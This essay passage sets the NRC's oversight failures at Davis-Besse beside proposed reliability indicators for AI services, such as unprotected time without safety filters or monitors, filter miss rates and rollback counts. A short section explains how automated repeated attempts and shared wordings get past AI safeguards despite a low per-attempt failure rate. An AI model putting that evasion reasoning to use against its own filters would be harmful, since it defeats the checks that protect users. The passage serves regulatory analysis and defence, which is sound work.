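Davis-Besse is an 882 MW reactor on Lake Erie in Ohio. In early March 2002, during a shutdown for inspection and refuelling, workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the fuel and its cooling water under pressure. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked tube in the lid and eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining was not designed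 to hold back the pressure, and it had begun to bulge.

The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that a break in the lining would have let the cooling water escape, and that the fuel would probably have melted if the backup systems had then failed. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. At an NRC meeting in February 2004, a speaker called the corrosion "close enough to an accident that it deserves our most serious attention".

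The corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years. From the start of the new oversight process in April 2000 until the discovery, Davis-Besse received nothing but green ratings, for its indicators and its inspections alike. Before that, the NRC had regarded its operator, FirstEnergy, as a good performer. (In the benchmarking study, the plant was one of those that senior managers had rated average.)

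One of the indicators covered leaks, but only those from a known source ("identified leakage"). It turned white when identified leakage exceeded 50% of the plant's limit. The leak in the lid was unidentified, so it didn't count. Even an indicator of unidentified leakage with the same 50% threshold would have stayed green, because the plant was losing 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute and the limit was 1. FirstEnergy later estimated the leak beside the cavity at 0.025 gallons a minute, or 2.5% of the limit.

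Compared with the plant's own past, the figures looked much worse.

| Sign | Earlier | From late 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Unidentified leakage, gallons a minute | 0.06 or less | Up to 0.8, then 0.15 to 0.25 after a valve repair in 1999 |
| Cleaning boric acid off the air coolers | Seldom necessary | 28 times by May 2001 |
| Replacing filters on the radiation monitors | Monthly | Weekly at first, later sometimes daily |

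From May 1999 the filters also collected fine rust particles, which a laboratory concluded had probably come from a very small steam leak. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) considered this information critical and concluded that the event was preventable.

#### The pressure to keep producing

After another plant found large cracks in similar tubes, the NRC asked operators in August 2001 to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its refuelling outage at the end of March, and the two sides agreed on mid-February. The NRC estimated that the cracks raised the frequency of core damage by 5.4 in 100,000 per year. That increase falls in the yellow band on the scale used to set the scram thresholds, yet every indicator at the plant was green. The GAO found that the estimate was too low, and the NRC had made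 it before anyone knew about the cavity.

A separate inspection outage in December would also have lowered the plant's capability factor. There is no evidence that FirstEnergy delayed the inspection to protect an indicator, and lost revenue is a stronger motive. But the GAO describes a pattern of FirstEnergy putting production first. The restart schedule determined how much boric acid workers could clean off the lid. FirstEnergy also put off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect for more than a decade, mainly because of cost. Without it, staff had to look through 18 openings, each five by seven inches.

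Davis-Besse's good output figures were therefore partly a result of neglected maintenance. The neglect eventually made the plant very unreliable, with a two-year shutdown that cost about $640 million. The institute's claim may well hold over ten or twenty years, but an operator can improve its figures for several years by postponing maintenance.

### The NRC's reply: indicators need inspection

In its guidance, the NRC pairs its indicators with inspections and warns that the indicators don't cover every aspect of a plant. It also expects a few serious events to occur with little or no warning from the indicators.

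This is a good answer to anyone who expects a scram rate to reveal a corroded lid, but it is less convincing for Davis-Besse, where inspection failed as well. The resident inspectors knew about the leakage and the clogged filters. A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown one of them photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector didn't remember the photographs, but told the GAO he wouldn't have thought the condition significant at the time. Regional staff weren't alarmed either, partly because the leakage was below the limit.

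The GAO also found that the NRC inspected Davis-Besse less and asked fewer questions because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. Inspections can't make up for gaps in the indicators if regulators inspect less when the indicators look good. A regulator should therefore choose some plants at random for in-depth inspection, without excluding those with perfect records.

Some evidence suggests that combining indicators with inspections works better than the earlier process did. In a 2006 audit, GAO found that the worst performers between 2001 and 2005 tended to have problems with human error and with finding and fixing faults, which inspectors look for and the indicators don't measure directly. In 2016, Lochbaum counted only two reactors that had shut down for more than a year under the new process, compared with nearly two a year in the period before. He acknowledged that a lenient regulator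 could produce the same numbers, but considered the new process far superior.

The leakage indicator has hardly changed. After Davis-Besse, a group of NRC and industry staff agreed that the indicator should track unidentified leakage and compare it with the plant's normal level. The NRC's guidance from January 2025 still defines the indicator by identified leakage.

An AI regulator without resident inspectors would depend even more on its indicators than a nuclear regulator does. People inside the company may notice a problem before the indicators show it, as OpenAI's expert testers did with the GPT-4o update, so they need a way to report concerns that no figure supports.

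### When nearly every result is green

Under the NRC's 95% rule, roughly 100 reactors with eight indicators each for scrams, power changes and safety systems would have about 40 results outside the green band, but in 2005 there were nine. The NRC's *Performance Indicator Program Evaluation* found that the share of results worse than green across all the public indicators fell from 1.18% in 2000 to 0.34% in 2005.

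This was partly because plants had improved. But NRC staff doubted that the indicators could still help identify a declining plant. In 2005 they proposed calculating the scram rate per 7,950 hours instead of 7,000, because reactors were now running about 91% of the year, up from 80%. A reactor with three scrams in 7,900 critical hours would then have had a rate of 3.02 instead of 2.66, which would have moved it into the white band. The industry objected that the change would raise the standard above a level the NRC had already accepted, and the NRC still uses 7,000 hours.

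Operators also argued that the thresholds had prompted safety improvements that the data didn't capture. That is plausible, since a plant manager who sees a rate approaching 3.0 has good reason to act before it gets there. An indicator can therefore be useful to the operator even when it is always green, but it is much less useful to an outsider trying to find the plant with a hidden problem.

Good reliability figures are only weak evidence that a plant is safe, though poor ones are a reason to investigate. Suppose, for illustration, that one plant in 100 has a serious hidden fault, and that 90% of plants with such a fault have only green indicators, compared with 95% of sound plants. For an outsider who sees a completely green record, the chance of a hidden fault falls only from 1% to 0.95%. If any indicator is outside green, the chance rises to 2%.

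Of more than 4,000 inspection findings between 2001 and 2005, 97% were also green. Unlike a green indicator, which means only that performance was in the normal range, a green finding records an actual fault of low significance. Sites had between 15 and 141 green findings each, so the count still distinguished between them, although inspectors at some sites may have looked harder. The equivalent for AI services is to publish minor faults and the numbers behind each colour.

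### Measuring protection directly: the Mitigating System Performance Index

A backup generator that won't start doesn't reduce a plant's output until someone discovers the fault. A plant can therefore have an excellent capacity factor while its emergency equipment is in poor condition. The NRC measures this equipment separately with the Mitigating System Performance Index, which it adopted in April 2006 to replace simpler counts of unavailable hours.

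Each reactor has an index for each of five systems: emergency power, high-pressure water injection, heat removal, residual heat removal and cooling water. The index combines two things:

- unavailability, the share of time in which equipment was out of service when it should have been ready
- unreliability, the chance that equipment fails to start or keep running when needed

Both are compared with an industry baseline and weighted by their effect on core damage frequency in a model of that particular plant:

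Index = added risk from unavailability + added risk from unreliability

The index covers the last twelve quarters. It is rated white above 1 in a million per year, yellow above 10 in a million and red above 100 in a million. A system can also be rated white for exceeding a separate performance limit. The index can be negative if equipment performs better than the baseline.

Suppose a plant's emergency generators were out of service 1.8% of the time, against a baseline of 1.0%, and their chance of failing was 0.2 percentage points below the baseline. In this plant's model, each percentage point of either measure changes the risk by 2 in a million per year. The index is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2, or 1.2 in a million, which is white. At a plant with an extra source of backup power, a percentage point might add only 0.5 in a million. The same record would give that plant an index of 0.3 in a million,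 which is green.

Combining the time equipment is out of service with how often it fails matters because the two can move in opposite directions. The Nuclear Energy Institute found that safety equipment was out of service for testing and maintenance slightly more than in the early 1990s, because plants now do more of this work while the reactor is running. This helps output by leaving less work for refuelling outages. The equipment also fails much less often, so the calculated risk still fell.

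The weights are only as accurate as the models used to calculate them. Before the index came into use, NRC staff compared their own models with the plants' models and found about 265 components whose importance differed significantly between the two. They resolved most of these differences and found weaknesses in both sets of models.

The index wouldn't have shown the corrosion that was slowly thinning the reactor lid at Davis-Besse either. The lid is not standby equipment, so it had no unavailable hours to count.

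### Unprotected time: an AI counterpart

An AI service also has equipment that contributes nothing to output. Safety filters block some harmful requests and answers, and monitoring systems look for misuse or for dangerous behaviour by the model. A provider could report how long it ran without them:

Unprotected time = hours the service ran without a working filter or monitor ÷ hours the service ran

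The proposed indicator would be 0.27% for a hypothetical filter that was out for 6 hours in a quarter of 2,184 hours. No agreed risk model exists to supply weights, so the provider should report each filter and monitor separately, along with the share of requests affected.

This figure would correct a bad incentive. When a safety filter breaks, the provider can stop answering requests, which lowers availability, or answer them unfiltered, which leaves it at 100%. In the Gemini disruption described earlier, customers received errors, apparently because a safety filter had broken. If a report gave only availability, the provider would have looked better had it answered every request unfiltered.

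However, unprotected time would miss most of what determines whether the filter protects anyone. Suppose the filter catches 90% of harmful requests when it is working:

Share that gets through = 1 − (0.9973 × 0.90) = 10.2%

Without the six-hour outage, the filter would still have missed 10.0% of harmful requests. The outage added only about 0.2 percentage points, so an AI report also needs an equivalent of unreliability, which would measure how often the filter fails while it is running. The provider could send known harmful requests through the live filter every day and publish the share it missed.

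Regular tests would also help establish when silent failures began. If a weekly test shows that a monitor has stopped working, nobody may know when it stopped. Counting downtime from the last successful test is strict, but it gives the provider a reason to test daily. Neither figure covers new methods of attack or kinds of harm the filter was never built to recognise.

### Whether AI is too different from a reactor

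People use AI for almost anything, some deliberately misuse it, the models keep changing, and millions of users can encounter the same fault. A sceptic could reject the whole comparison with nuclear plants on these grounds, but each difference makes only some indicators unsuitable, and not the same ones.

| Difference | Defeats | Leaves usable |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended use | A single failure rate for everything the model does | Availability, rollback counts, failure rates for defined tasks |
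| Deliberate misuse | Random tests as evidence of resistance to attack; unprotected time as a full measure of protection | Availability, rollback counts, failure rates in ordinary use |
| Constant change | Averages of model quality over several years | Availability of a product, rollbacks per release, unprotected time |
| One fault shared by millions | Statistics that treat each failure as independent; event counts as a measure of harm | Share of requests lost, number of distinct faults, exposure and severity of each fault |

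#### Open-ended use

No list of tasks can cover everything people ask of a general chatbot, so an overall failure rate always depends on which tasks someone chose to include. But operators can still count how many requests went unanswered, or how often a refund agent paid the wrong amount. They can also record rollbacks, whatever customers were doing at the time.

#### Deliberate misuse

The strongest objection to using these figures as evidence of safety is that equipment failure rates assume nobody is trying to cause the failure. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 gets a dangerous answer from an AI system. Someone who makes 20 attempts has a 0.2% chance of getting one, but a program that makes 50,000 independent attempts has a 99.3% chance. An attacker who finds a wording that works can also share it, after which the original rate is a poor guide to how often attempts succeed.

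The Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles security against deliberate attacks separately from reliability, and keeps its security indicator confidential so as not to help an adversary. An AI regulator should likewise rely on expert teams that try to break the safeguards, and shouldn't accept a low failure rate in ordinary use as a substitute.

#### Constant change

A three-year average like the one in the Mitigating System Performance Index would combine several generations of AI models. Such long averages are therefore unsuitable for answer quality but still useful for availability, which measures the service customers received, whichever model was running. Frequent releases make the number of rollbacks per release more informative, because they provide more evidence about the provider's testing.

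#### One fault shared by millions

Reactors share faults too. By late 2001, operators had found cracked tubes at all six of the other reactors from Davis-Besse's manufacturer. AI faults differ mainly in scale and speed, since a provider can give a new fault to all its users within a day. A low event count can therefore hide a great deal of harm, so reports should include the number of requests affected alongside each rollback.

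A shared fault can also be easier to deal with in AI systems than in reactors, because a provider can often withdraw a faulty version for everyone at once. Each operator with cracked tubes had to shut down its own reactor to repair them.
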